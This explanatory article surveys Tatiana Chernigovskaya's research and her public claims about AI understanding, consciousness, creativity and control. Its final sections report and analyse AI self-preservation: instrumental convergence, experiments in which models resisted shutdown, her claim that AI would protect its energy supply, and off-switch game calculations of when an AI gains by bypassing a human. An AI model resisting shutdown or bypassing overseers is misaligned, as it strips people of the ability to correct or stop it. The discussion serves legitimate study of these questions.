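# Tatiana Chernigovskaya on the limits and dangers of artificial intelligence

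## Who Tatiana Chernigovskaya is and what she has studied

Tatiana Vladimirovna Chernigovskaya (born 7 February 1947 in Leningrad, now St Petersburg) is a Russian neurolinguist, a scientist who studies how the brain handles language. She directs the Institute for Cognitive Studies at St Petersburg University and has a wide audience in Russia as a lecturer and television presenter. In talks and interviews, she argues that artificial intelligence does not understand as people do but could still escape human control, and that people who let it think for them may lose the ability to think.

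Her recent remarks often concern large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and DeepSeek, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. When she discusses understanding, she relies on the difference between syntax (the rules for combining symbols) and semantics (what the symbols mean). "Semantic gap" is her term for the difference between a machine that handles symbols and a person who grasps their meaning. She also appeals to qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as how pain feels or red looks. Another of her appeals is to the possibility that thought involves non-computable processes, which no computer program can reproduce. In discussions of AI, loss of control means that people can no longer correct, limit or switch off a system. Cognitive offloading is psychologists' term for handing a mental task, such as remembering or drafting, to a tool.

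### Career

Chernigovskaya studied languages before she studied the brain. She took a degree in English philology in Leningrad, specialising in experimental phonetics, the measurement of speech sounds. In 1972 she joined the Sechenov Institute of Evolutionary Physiology and Biochemistry. According to St Petersburg University's Russian-language biography, *Татьяна Владимировна Черниговская*, she worked there until 1998, in laboratories for bioacoustics, the differences between the brain's hemispheres and the comparative physiology of the senses. Her 1977 dissertation, in physiology, dealt with how people hear slow rises and falls in the loudness of sounds and speech. Her second, higher dissertation, in 1993, was on the evolution of language and cognition and counted towards both linguistics and physiology.

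Chernigovskaya has been a professor at St Petersburg University since 1995. She initiated the university's master's programmes in psycholinguistics and in cognitive studies, the first in Russia. The university's English profile of her, *Chernigovskaya Tatiana*, lists papers from the 1980s on bilingual speakers and the brain's two hemispheres, and later work on reading, schizophrenia, ambiguous sentences and the origins of language.

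### Rules or associations

The part of this research most relevant to AI is about how people produce one form of a verb from another. An English speaker can add *-ed* to a new verb at once, but has to learn separately that the past tense of *think* is *thought*. Psychologists have disagreed for decades about how the mind produces each kind of form.

The psychologist Steven Pinker defended the rule-based position, which holds that speakers use two systems for verb forms, computing regular ones with a symbolic rule and retrieving irregular ones from associative memory. If so, common irregular forms should come more easily than rare ones, while frequency should make no difference to regular forms. Connectionism is the view that the mind learns by strengthening associations in a network, without separate stored rules. On this view, the same network produces *walked* and *thought*, and frequency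 should affect both. On a third, mixed position, speakers have several rules of different status, some broad and others confined to small groups of words.

English is a poor place to settle the matter, since it has one large regular class and a small number of exceptions. Russian has eleven classes of verb in the standard description, and five of them are productive, meaning that new verbs can join them. Kireev, Slioussar and colleagues (2015), in *Changes in functional connectivity within the fronto-temporal brain network*, a study that Chernigovskaya co-authored, illustrate the difficulty with three verbs whose infinitives all end in *-at'*:

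- *delat'*, "to do", gives *delajut*, "they do". The speaker adds a *j*, which sounds like the *y* in "yes".
- *pisat'*, "to write", gives *pishut*, "they write". The *a* drops out, *s* turns into *sh* and the stress moves.
- *derzhat'*, "to hold", gives *derzhat*, "they hold". The *a* drops out here too, but the verb takes its ending from a different set.

The infinitive does not show which pattern applies. A speaker who works by rule has to remove the infinitive ending, recover the underlying stem, choose a set of endings and make any cuts and consonant changes the class requires. A speaker who works by association copies the whole pattern of a familiar verb that sounds similar. The first-person singular of the invented verb *atat'* could be either *ataju* (on the model of *delat'*) or *achu* (on the model of *pisat'*).

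In *Generation of Complex Verbal Morphology in First and Second Language Acquisition*, Gor and Chernigovskaya (2003) used this uncertainty to compare two kinds of learner. Kira Gor, a linguist at the University of Maryland, tested 20 American students at the end of their second semester of Russian. The other group was 20 children at a St Petersburg kindergarten: five aged four, nine aged five and six aged six. Everyone did the same 60 verbs from four classes. Each class contained five common verbs, five rare ones and five that the researchers invented by changing the beginning of a common verb. The experimenter spoke a short sentence with the verb in the past tense and asked what "they" and "I" are doing today. A week later the participants repeated the task with infinitives.

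Two of the classes can be identified from the past tense, and both groups did well on them. The Americans chose the right pattern for 86.2% and 79.5% of these verbs, and the children for 72.5% and 73.7%. The other two classes, those of *delat'* and *pisat'*, look alike in the past tense. Speakers use the *delat'* pattern by default. The Americans applied it to 62.7% of the verbs that required it and to 58.5% of those that required the *pisat'* pattern, so they barely distinguished the two classes. For the children, the figures were 75.4% and 39.3%.

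That difference could simply mean that the children knew the real verbs. The invented verbs are the better test because only their resemblance to a real verb could lead a speaker to prefer one class over the other.

| Group | Default answers to invented verbs modelled on the *delat'* class | Default answers to invented verbs modelled on the *pisat'* class |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 4 | 74% | 68% |
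| Children aged 5 | 59% | 38.9% |
| Children aged 6 | 50% | 30% |
| American students | 71% | 65% |

Unlike the Americans, the older children were sensitive to the resemblance. After choosing a pattern, the Americans also picked the wrong set of endings or left out a consonant change more often than the children did, although the class determines both. The Americans seemed to know separate rules and apply them unevenly, whereas the children learned a pattern as a whole and applied it more accurately as they grew older. Gor and Chernigovskaya concluded that children depend more on association, and adult learners more on discrete rules.

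The evidence for this is only suggestive. The five four-year-olds distinguished the two sets of invented verbs no better than the students did, so the evidence for association comes from the fifteen older children. The Americans also didn't know most of the real verbs, as the paper acknowledges, and people can't be guided by resemblance to words they don't know. The contrast may therefore reflect vocabulary and schooling as much as two ways of processing language. The form of the question also mattered. Past tenses drew more default answers than infinitives did, although both contain the same information about the stem.

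Chernigovskaya (2014) reported in the slides of a talk, *Debates on Mental Lexicon and its Cerebral Basis*, that adult native speakers extend the default pattern even to invented verbs with endings that no real verb of that class has. A purely associative account does not predict this, because speakers have no similar verb to copy. Yet Russian children overextend several patterns in turn, which fits badly with a theory of one default rule plus memory for everything else. She therefore leaned towards the mixed position.

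Brain scans have since added some support for a special default. Kireev and colleagues scanned 21 native speakers as they produced verb forms aloud, and found that a language area in the left frontal lobe worked more closely with the temporal lobes on both sides for verbs in the default class than for those in small, unproductive classes. But the default class is also the most frequent, so frequency could have explained the result. In a follow-up, *Exploring the nature of morphological regularity* (2024), Slioussar, Korotkov, Chernigovskaya and colleagues scanned 24 people using three verb classes that let them separate these factors. Default status mattered more than the size of the class or its productivity.

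The same dispute divided early AI researchers, because each account of how people speak also suggests a way to build a machine that can. If people use symbolic rules, a programmer can try to write the rules down, but if they use associations, it makes more sense to build a network and let examples adjust its connections. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland presented a network that produced English past-tense forms without any symbolic rules, and two years later Pinker and Alan Prince published a long critique of it. Large language models descend from the network approach. Their fluency is good evidence that a machine can produce grammatical sentences without a programmer's list of rules, but it does not show that people do it the same way. Experiments on verb endings do not test whether such a machine understands what it writes.

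Chernigovskaya studies language and the brain and does not build AI systems. St Petersburg University lists artificial intelligence among her research interests, and since 2019 she has had an advisory role on a Russian Academy of Sciences council on the methodology of AI and cognitive research. She can draw on her own experiments when she discusses how people process language, but she depends on other people's work when she discusses what AI systems can do or whether engineers could contain them. Her position gives her claims on those subjects no more weight than those of any other informed outsider.

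### The book

Her best-known book is *The Cheshire Smile of Schrödinger's Cat*, a collection of articles from nearly half a century of work. In a note at the start of the Bulgarian edition, *Мозък, език и съзнание* (2022), she explains that she wrote an introduction and short commentaries instead of editing the old articles. The book includes experiments on how people recognise monkey calls, studies of patients who have lost language after brain damage, and a chapter on Russian verbs under the heading of rules, probabilities and analogies.

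The title refers to two cats. In the physicist Erwin Schrödinger's thought experiment, a cat sits in a closed box with a radioactive nucleus that has an even chance of decaying and releasing poison. Until somebody opens the box, quantum mechanics describes the nucleus as a mixture of decayed and intact, and so the cat as both dead and alive. Chernigovskaya asks whether the study of the mind faces a similar problem, in which looking selects one version of what is there. She uses the Cheshire cat, which fades until only its smile remains, as an image for the meanings of words, which shift with context and can disappear.

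The book starts from the hypothesis that language is an interface between the brain, consciousness and the world. Ambiguity is central to Chernigovskaya's account. She writes that in human language, unlike in computer languages, 1 ≠ 1, because context decides what an expression means. This ambiguity can be useful. She cites research on several languages in which the shortest and most frequent words were the most ambiguous, which lets speakers reuse a small stock of words and leave the rest to context. She introduces qualia through Schrödinger, who held that a physical picture of the world without colour, sound, heat and cold leaves out something real.

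The introduction contains both sides of her later position on AI. She calls the hope that artificial systems will approach human cognition unjustified. A few pages later, she expects an AI with goals, emotions and even egoism to appear in the foreseeable future if consciousness is a product of complexity.

### Public role

Chernigovskaya has presented and appeared in many popular science programmes and films, and the Russian Academy of Sciences gave her its 2017 gold medal for promoting scientific knowledge. In March 2025 she received the OGANESSON Prize for popularising science and for research across neurobiology, linguistics and psychology. When asked about recent discoveries in an interview on that occasion for St Petersburg University's *Tatiana Chernigovskaya* (2025), she said that nothing she had done in science qualified as one.

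The Russian press quotes Chernigovskaya constantly, but readers can't always check the quotations. In September 2026, RuNews24.ru's *«Не общайтесь с придурками»* (2026) used "Don't associate with idiots" in its headline and presented it as tough advice from Professor Chernigovskaya. The summary beneath says that her phrases instantly become quotations, but neither it nor the headline names a lecture, an interview or a date. A few weeks earlier, НИА Нижний Новгород's *Татьяна Черниговская*, a regional news agency's report, quoted her as saying that she knew several people with perfect memories who were "very unintelligent". That report names the occasion, a conference on cognitive science in Nizhny Novgorod, and explains her point that a large store of information is not the same as understanding. Only quotations with this kind of context are usable as evidence of what she thinks.

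Some of her well-sourced remarks are about subjects far from her research. Lipich interviewed her for the news agency RIA Novosti, in *Tatiana Chernigovskaya*, after she attended a conference on animal consciousness in India in May 2023. Much of the conversation was about Buddhism, and near the end Lipich asked whether spells, curses and other ways of affecting a person by words really work. "I am certain that it works," Chernigovskaya answered, adding that she could not explain why scientifically. That would take an experiment that recorded every effect on a bewitched person, which she thought impossible today. She considered the matter, like the soul, to be outside the natural sciences.

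She said openly that she had no evidence, but her answer is still hard to defend. If a curse changes how somebody feels or behaves, researchers can look for the change. If nobody can detect any change, it is unclear what she is certain of. Words can plainly frighten or comfort people, but her claim went further than that. In her interviews, she can state findings and personal convictions within minutes of each other and in the same confident tone.

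## Her claim that AI does not understand

Chernigovskaya made this claim at length in two recent talks. One was at the Russian Academy of Sciences conference "Artificial Intelligence and Consciousness", which MGIMO AI Centre's *International Interdisciplinary Conference 'Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence'* dates to 23–25 October 2024. The other was a lecture on 24 August 2026 at the cognitive science conference in Nizhny Novgorod.

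In Moscow she said that the semantic gap between artificial and natural intelligence was still open, even if it seemed to have closed. In the account that St Petersburg University republished, she named these differences:

- AI thinks only syntactically, whereas people also think semantically and pragmatically, which means taking account of context and of what a speaker is trying to do.
- It has no body, and human cognition involves the body as well as the brain.
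- It has no society of its own. AI systems communicate with each other only as people wish.
- It has no shared knowledge or common sense.
- It cannot construct its own picture of the world. Facts need interpretation, and a scientist interprets them in the light of a theory.
- It cannot reproduce itself.

She also asked whether AI has anything like the brain's mechanisms for coping with a world in which many things change at once.

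"But the key word is 'yet'," she said of the gap. With that qualification, most of the list describes the state of engineering in 2024. Engineers can put a program in a robot, and they already run large teams of AI agents that exchange messages, though at people's request. The point about syntax doesn't depend on the state of engineering, because if a machine only ever manipulates symbols, a body and a society would just give it more symbols to manipulate.

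The best-known argument for that point is the Chinese room, which the American philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book. He uses it to match the Chinese characters that come in to others that he sends out, going only by their shapes. Readers outside find his answers sensible, although he understands none of the Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer doesn't understand either, because it too only follows rules for symbols. Critics reply that the man is part of a system that might understand Chinese as a whole, even if he does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and still know no Chinese. Philosophers have not settled the matter. In the reported talk, Chernigovskaya asserted the conclusion without arguing for it.

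### Compression and pictures of the world

In her Nizhny Novgorod lecture, Chernigovskaya cited the philosopher David Chalmers and distinguished understanding from thinking. "Understanding is compression," she said, according to НИА Нижний Новгород. On this view, someone who understands a long novel can say what it is ultimately about.

Compression also has an exact meaning in information theory, and in that sense language models are very good at it. A program that predicts text well can store it in less space, because a word it gave probability *p* takes up −log₂ *p* bits. A word with an even chance takes one bit, and a word with one chance in 1,024 takes ten. Training a model to predict better therefore trains it to compress better. Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, found that a model trained mainly on text could shrink image fragments and recorded speech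 further than PNG and FLAC, the standard formats for those jobs, ignoring the size of the model itself.

Chernigovskaya presumably meant the everyday sense, getting the point. But language models can also summarise a text, so her definition does not distinguish them from people on either reading. She needs a further condition, which she gave in the same lecture. НИА Нижний Новгород reported her as saying that AI has no real picture of the world but can behave as if it had one because it was trained so well. In her view, one sign that it lacks such a picture is its difficulty in carrying knowledge from one field to another and relating it to physical things.

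SecurityLab's *А ИИ вообще разумен?* (2026) recounts an example of that difficulty from the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. A chatbot explaining how to repair a dishwasher says to press the red button to the left of the door, but the machine has two red buttons. A person would look at it and probably work out which one to press. A chatbot that can write the instructions may not be able to do that.

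In *Проблема понимания и искусственный интеллект*, the Russian computer scientist O. P. Kuznetsov gives a reason why a picture of the world would depend on having a body or a society. He defines understanding as interpretation in terms of a person's picture of the world. He holds that people form this picture by acting in their surroundings, and that the meanings in it rest on biological and social goals. On this account, a system that has only processed descriptions of the world lacks what it needs to interpret a text.

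Researchers can partly test whether a network trained on sequences of symbols can form any model of what lies behind them. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The network learned to predict legal moves, and the researchers could read the state of each square from its internal activity. When they altered that activity to change a piece on the internal "board", the network predicted moves that were legal in the altered position. It was evidently using this board rather than relying only on memorised common sequences.

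Such a model can also be badly wrong while its predictions are good. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained networks on taxi routes through Manhattan. The networks gave nearly perfect directions, but the street map implied by their answers contained roads that do not and could not exist. When the researchers closed one per cent of the streets, one network's accuracy dropped to about two thirds.

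Both experiments used small networks trained for a single task, so they cannot show what the largest models contain. But they show that a network can build a partial picture of something it has never seen, so Chernigovskaya's statement is too sweeping. The taxi study supports her warning that convincing behaviour is poor evidence of a sound picture.

### Whether the brain is a computer

In earlier work she argued that the human brain does something no computer can. She wrote in a two-page paper of 2020, and in the same words in a longer paper of 2021, that it is now clear that the brain's activity goes beyond computation and that its highest achievements, in art and in science, are not algorithmic. In both papers she also denied that the brain is built like a Turing machine, the abstract computer that Alan Turing described in 1936, which reads and writes symbols one at a time according to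 fixed rules. In the longer paper she compared the brain instead to baroque painting. Like Caravaggio, she wrote, it picks faces and objects out of the darkness, and it creates information as well as processing it.

Neither paper offers a proof. The brain's construction cannot provide one, because many things unlike a Turing machine, such as the weather, can still be calculated. The question is whether a program could reproduce the results of the brain's activity, and here Chernigovskaya has relied on the British physicist Roger Penrose. In a talk reported in St Petersburg University's *We don't have the faintest idea how reflexivity occurs in the brain*, she cited his view that some of what the brain does is non-computable. If so, modelling its higher functions is impossible in principle, however much computers improve.

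Penrose made his argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), building on one by the philosopher John Lucas. Penrose's argument starts from a theorem about formal systems that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them.

1. Take any consistent formal system F that includes basic arithmetic and whose proofs a computer could check. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that in effect states "F cannot prove G".
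2. If F is consistent, it cannot prove G. So G is true.
3. Now suppose that some program captures everything that human mathematicians are able to establish. The program corresponds to a formal system, which we can call F.
4. Mathematicians trust their own methods, so they accept that F is consistent. By step 2, they can see that G is true.
5. But F cannot prove G. The mathematicians have established something that the program cannot, which contradicts step 3. Therefore no such program exists.

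Penrose concluded that the brain must make use of some non-computable physical process, and he looked for it in quantum mechanics.

The standard objection is to step 4. Gödel's theorem shows mathematicians only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and a program can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematicians would have to know that F is consistent, and F is supposed to describe all of their own mathematical reasoning. It would be enormously complicated, and they might not even recognise it as theirs. Their methods could also be inconsistent even if they trust them. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years on a foundation for arithmetic before Bertrand Russell pointed out a contradiction in it in a 1902 letter to him. Penrose replied that mathematicians correct such mistakes and that his argument concerns only what they hold to be beyond doubt. That still does not show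 that they could know the entire system to be consistent, and few logicians accept the argument.

Chernigovskaya's use of Penrose is also hard to reconcile with her stress on "yet". If human thought includes a non-computable process, no future program will understand as humans do, whereas "yet" implies that one might. She could hold both views only if she expected a new kind of machine that uses the same physics as the brain.

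In the same talk she tried to convey the brain's complexity with a calculation. There are about 85 billion neurons, each can be in five states, and each has about 10,000 connections:

85,000,000,000 × 5 × 10,000 = 4,250,000,000,000,000

That is 4.25 quadrillion, which she called astronomical. At one byte per item, it would come to 4.25 petabytes, which a data centre can hold. The number of states the brain could be in would be far larger. If each neuron had five possible states, the brain would have 5 to the power of 85 billion, a number with about 59 billion digits.

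No computer could list all of those states, but a system with a finite number of states that moves between them by fixed rules is computable in principle, however many it has. By describing neurons as switches with five positions, Chernigovskaya made the brain sound more like a computer than she intended.

The same doubt about computation applies to copying a mind into a machine, since a digital copy would leave out the brain's highest functions if they are non-algorithmic. In a second paper of 2021, she asked whether people could ever reproduce their inner world as well as their intellect, and why they would want to. One possible motive she raised was achieving immortality by digitising our thoughts and emotions, but she did not say whether this would work.

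### Consciousness and imitation

Consciousness is a separate question from understanding, because a machine might understand a text without feeling anything. Chernigovskaya often moves between the two, and her definition of consciousness has changed. In her 2023 interview with RIA Novosti, which St Petersburg University republished, she rejected two extreme definitions: self-awareness alone, which by her estimate would exclude a sizeable share of humanity, and any response to the environment, which would include single-celled organisms. She preferred to speak of different types and levels of consciousness.

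On 11 September 2024, in another interview republished by St Petersburg University, she defined consciousness as the ability to reason, draw conclusions, evaluate oneself, and try to understand what someone else is thinking and act accordingly. She added that she could not guarantee that she would give the same answer the day after tomorrow. Six weeks later, at the Moscow conference, she equated consciousness with qualia.

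She is right that nobody has a settled definition, but the last two definitions lead to different conclusions about AI. Researchers can test for the abilities in the September definition, and current AI systems show several of them. If consciousness means qualia, a system could pass all those tests and still feel nothing.

When she talks about robots, she assumes the second meaning. In 2023 she described a humanoid robot that copies your facial expressions and sympathises with you until you start to cry. She called this a perfect imitation and "just good acting". The comparison is reasonable for language models, which learn from what people have written about their feelings and would probably talk convincingly about emotions whether or not they had any. According to SecurityLab's summary, the linguist Emily Bender says that readers automatically assume thoughts and intentions behind coherent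 text, and so supply the meaning themselves.

But an actor who pretends to grieve has a mind, so a good performance does not show that the performer lacks one. Chernigovskaya also asked whether such machines are zombies in the philosophical sense, beings that behave exactly as if they were conscious but are not. If that is the worry, a robot's behaviour cannot show whether it is conscious, because a zombie would by definition behave the same way as a conscious being. When asked in that interview whether AI could be conscious, she first answered that we do not know.

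She is readier to believe that animals are conscious. In 2024 she said that she could see consciousness in dogs, elephants and other higher animals but could not prove it. There is a good reason to treat animals and AI differently, because a dog has a nervous system much like ours and did not learn to whimper by studying human descriptions of pain. That reason depends on biology, though, and by August 2026 she seemed less sure that biology is essential. НИА Нижний Новгород asked her together whether cognition needs a biological basis and whether it could arise in non-biological systems, and gave her answer to both as "most likely, yes". She was probably answering the second question, since she went on to say that life takes different forms and that people should be more modest about recognising it.

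In the September 2024 interview, Olga Lipich told Chernigovskaya that 67% of respondents in America had said that AI has consciousness, a finding Lipich attributed to the psychologist Clara Colombatto. Chernigovskaya was surprised too and suggested repeating the survey in other cultures. The figure comes from Colombatto and Stephen Fleming (2024), who in *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* asked 300 US residents to rate ChatGPT's capacity for experience on a scale from 1 to 100. About a third chose the lowest rating, and the 67% are all those who chose anything higher. They attributed at least some possibility of experience to ChatGPT, but that doesn't mean they considered it conscious. RIA Novosti's *Member of the Russian Academy of Sciences assesses possibility* (2024) was more accurate when it reported that two thirds attributed "some degree" of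 consciousness to AI. People who used ChatGPT more gave higher ratings. The survey measured what people believe about chatbots, so it is not evidence about the chatbots themselves.

### Creativity and discovery

Chernigovskaya treats creativity as the strongest sign of what separates people from machines. Her favourite example is the Russian-American poet Joseph Brodsky. She said in 2023 that some things in his poems can perhaps be calculated, but not what makes them brilliant. She said that the poems may have come from intuition, and that nobody can calculate intuition because nobody knows how it works. But not knowing how intuition works does not mean it cannot be calculated, because people can build things that work before anyone can explain them, as they did with large language models.

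She has also said the opposite about intuition. In the second paper of 2021 she wrote that programs had overcome the semantic gap between intuition and logic. Her evidence included the chess program AlphaZero, which examined about 80,000 positions a second and beat a rival that examined 70 million. In April 2024 she told an audience in Moscow that intuition no longer belonged only to humans, according to Scientific Russia's *AI, culture of failure and the brain that creates worlds*. Six months later she said that the semantic gap remained open, but she was using the phrase for the wider gap between AI and human intelligence.

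At that April event she also said that AI had made works of art as good as those of humans. She showed *Pseudomnesia: The Electrician*, an image that the German artist Boris Eldagsen made with the AI generator DALL-E 2. It won a category of the open competition at the 2023 Sony World Photography Awards, which the report mistakenly calls the main prize. Eldagsen turned the award down.

In March 2025 she described asking leading art historians whether they could tell an original Caravaggio from a perfect copy by eye, without X-rays or paint analysis. They were sure they could. "I can just see it," they told her, as she recalled in St Petersburg University's *When a person relies on AI to solve complex cognitive problems* (2025). She compared this to the eye of a brilliant doctor and said that AI had not yet mastered such skills.

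The experts' confidence is weak evidence, because nobody had tested them. In 1937 Abraham Bredius, an authority on Vermeer, hailed a newly discovered painting as the artist's masterpiece, but it later proved to be a forgery by Han van Meegeren. The example also has little to do with AI, since Chernigovskaya said it made no difference whether a person or a machine had produced the copy. Experts who can spot both are detecting copies, not AI in particular. Recognising a Caravaggio is also a different skill from painting one.

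The better version of her case is in the 2021 papers. There she accepts that programs will eventually outdo people at writing like Pushkin or Mozart, if art is reduced to technique, leaving out the artist's personality and state of mind. For her, art is always somebody's interpretation of the world. She wrote that a program might have its own interpretation, but it would have nothing to do with the human world. Prizes for AI images do not refute this argument, because it makes the value of a work depend on who made it and why. For the same reason, it no longer implies that a machine's poems or pictures will be worse.

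Science is a harder test, because a proof is valid whoever finds it. In October 2024 Chernigovskaya asked what people would do if AI began to make discoveries like Isaac Newton's. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The problem is whether a smooth flow can break down under the equations that describe fluids. About 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find a proof that it can, with speeds becoming infinite under a smooth outside force, and a computer has checked the proof. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI adopted the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

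Whoever had the idea first, the proof shows that AI can perform at the highest level in mathematics without a human body or upbringing. It does not refute Penrose, since a program could in principle find any formal proof by searching through all of them. It also does not show that the agents understood fluids, let alone that they experienced anything. A proof checker confirms that each line follows from earlier ones by rule, regardless of what the symbols mean. If AI thinks only syntactically, as Chernigovskaya holds, then syntax can achieve far more than her contrast with human thought suggests.

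Newton's achievement was also of another kind. He found a law that explained the motions of the planets and of falling objects on Earth, rather than solving a problem that others had already stated in full. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa et al., 2025) tested whether a network trained on simulated planetary orbits would arrive at that law. The network predicted the orbits accurately. But when the researchers then trained it to predict the forces between the bodies, its answers implied a meaningless law of gravity, and a different one for different samples of data. That network was also small and specialised, so the result does not show the limits of the systems that now prove theorems. It is, however, a clear case of what Chernigovskaya described in Nizhny Novgorod, a system that behaves as if it had a picture of the world that it lacks.

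## Her claim that AI could not be switched off

Between 2023 and 2025 Chernigovskaya became more categorical in her claim that people could not stop a dangerous AI. In the 2023 RIA Novosti interview, which St Petersburg University republished, she said that very complex systems might develop a personality. She compared this to the Big Bang and said there would be no way out of it. "They will start suing us," she added. Her interviewer, Olga Lipich, replied that people would then unplug them. Chernigovskaya called this "tales for kids", because such machines would first make sure nobody could unplug them from anything they needed. She later said that an AI that took over humanity would find a way to keep its access to energy.

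By September 2024 she had shifted her emphasis from personality to opacity. In a second interview with Lipich, which St Petersburg University also republished, she said that programs were becoming more sophisticated and learning by themselves, and that their creators sometimes did not understand what the programs were doing or what logic they followed. Her example was AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with the help of a move that experts could not explain.

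In March 2025 she made the claim without conditions, telling St Petersburg University, "We will not be able to shut AI down." She said that some of her colleagues consider the fear of losing control alarmist, arguing that people created AI and can shut it down, and that this revealed their ignorance. Her only support was that AI already outperforms people at many tasks and will continue to improve.

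She has argued that a machine with a personality would have its own interests and would protect itself. She has also argued that people cannot reliably control a system that is more capable than they are and whose reasoning they cannot follow.

### Personality and goals

Chernigovskaya does not say what a machine personality would consist of. In her argument, it gives the machine a reason to keep running, but any goal could do that. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro pointed this out in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later used the term instrumental convergence for the general idea that very different goals lead to some of the same intermediate steps. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee. It cannot do this if it is off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if it does not value its own existence. As *The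 Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) explains, nobody has to program this motive in, because being disabled would stop a system from making further progress towards almost any objective.

In 2024 Chernigovskaya asked why anyone would worry if AI were just a program that solves certain tasks. Omohundro's argument gives a reason to worry even about such a program. Chernigovskaya also said the same year that people need to understand consciousness to protect themselves from something like it developing in AI. If a goal is enough to make a system dangerous, a search for signs of consciousness could miss it.

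Philosophers disagree about how strong this tendency would be. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a calculation by J. Dmitri Gallow, who considered an agent with randomly selected desires. He found some bias towards protecting those desires and keeping options open, but no better than even odds that the agent's choices would promote its survival. AI developers do not select goals at random, so the odds for a real system could be higher or lower.

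The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), objects that an AI may have several goals at once. Staying switched on helps the robot fetch coffee, but if it also cares about doing what people want, it has a reason to stop when they ask. He adds that a human catastrophe would itself frustrate many goals. An argument that AI would resist shutdown even if this led to catastrophe has to assume that it cares little about human welfare, or that something else outweighs it. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, who would generally rather eat the disgusting thing he has picked up, but prefers to drop it once told to. An engineer could try to build an AI whose preferences also change when somebody asks.

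Thorstad also reviews experiments in which some leading models resisted shutdown, though often less when given clearer instructions. He considers the experiments too limited to show what an AI would do if a catastrophe were at stake.

Neither of Chernigovskaya's arguments depends on AI being conscious, so her warning is consistent with her view that AI does not understand. A program could block its off switch without knowing what the switch is, just as a chess program can defend its king without knowing what a king is. According to НИА Нижний Новгород, she said in August 2026 that AI can behave as if it had a picture of the world, which is all her arguments require.

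Her claim that AI could not be switched off is still in some tension with her doubts about what AI understands. To protect its power supply, an AI would have to anticipate what people would do in a situation it had never met. A system with a faulty picture of the world might fail in such a situation, as the network trained on Manhattan taxi routes did when the researchers closed some streets.

### AlphaGo's move

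The move Chernigovskaya described was the 37th in the second game of the match, which AlphaGo won 4–1. Professional commentators at first suspected it was a mistake. AlphaGo had estimated the chance that a human player would choose the move at about one in 10,000.

Its developers nevertheless understood a good deal about how it played. One network, trained on human games and then on games against itself, proposed moves. Another estimated who would win from a given position, and a search procedure used both to look ahead. The developers knew that AlphaGo chose the moves it rated most likely to lead to victory, but nobody at DeepMind could have predicted move 37. A programmer who could predict all of AlphaGo's moves could have played as well as it did.

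AlphaGo is good evidence that a program can surprise its makers, but not that they were unable to stop it. It could place stones or resign, but it had no way to affect its power supply. Difficulty understanding how a program makes decisions would matter more if the program could run code and use other computers, especially if its developers were also unsure what goal it had learned.

### The off-switch game

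*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turns the dispute into a mathematical problem about when an AI would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. In the model, an AI is considering an action that may be good or bad for a person. It can act immediately without consulting the person, propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the AI off, or switch itself off, which has a value of zero.

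Suppose that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The average value of acting at once is

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

If the AI waits and the person always judges correctly, the person allows the good action and stops the bad one. The average value of waiting is then

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The AI does better by letting the person decide, because its goal is to do what is good for the person, and it can learn from the person's decision whether the action is good. It therefore has no survival instinct to overcome.

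People make mistakes, however. If the person judges wrongly with probability *e*, they allow a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*:

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*.

This is more than 2 only while *e* is below 0.4. A person who decided by tossing a coin would bring the average down to 1, and the AI would do better to bypass them. The outcome also depends on how confident the AI is that the action is good:

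| AI's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Waiting is better while |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 − 10*e* | *e* is below 0.4 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 − 10*e* | *e* is below 0.1 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10*e* | *e* is below 0.01 |

In each case the AI should wait only if the person is wrong less often than the AI would be by going ahead. This makes Chernigovskaya's second argument more precise. A more capable AI will often have good reason to be confident, so it can tolerate less human error. If people cannot follow its reasoning, they will also misjudge its proposals more often. Both effects weaken its reason to leave the switch alone.

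People would sometimes want an AI that its user cannot switch off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not give the child an off switch. The danger is an AI that is wrong about what people want but confident that it is right. Its designers cannot solve this by making it as unsure as possible, because an AI with no idea what people want would be of little use to them.

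The encouraging result depends on several assumptions:

- The AI's only aim is the person's benefit, and it is unsure what that requires.
- The person is at least roughly rational, and the AI knows how reliable they are.
- The person knows everything relevant that the AI knows.
- Asking costs nothing, and there is only one decision to make.
- The AI has no other way of finding out what the person wants.

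The first assumption is the most important because an AI with a fixed goal of its own learns nothing about whether that goal is worth pursuing when a person reaches for the switch, and it can only lose by waiting. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon reached a similar result in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) for people who choose inconsistently between options they can barely tell apart. In their version, the AI learns a person's wishes from the person's choices, such as which of two risottos has the better amount of butter. It still has a reason to leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about those wishes.

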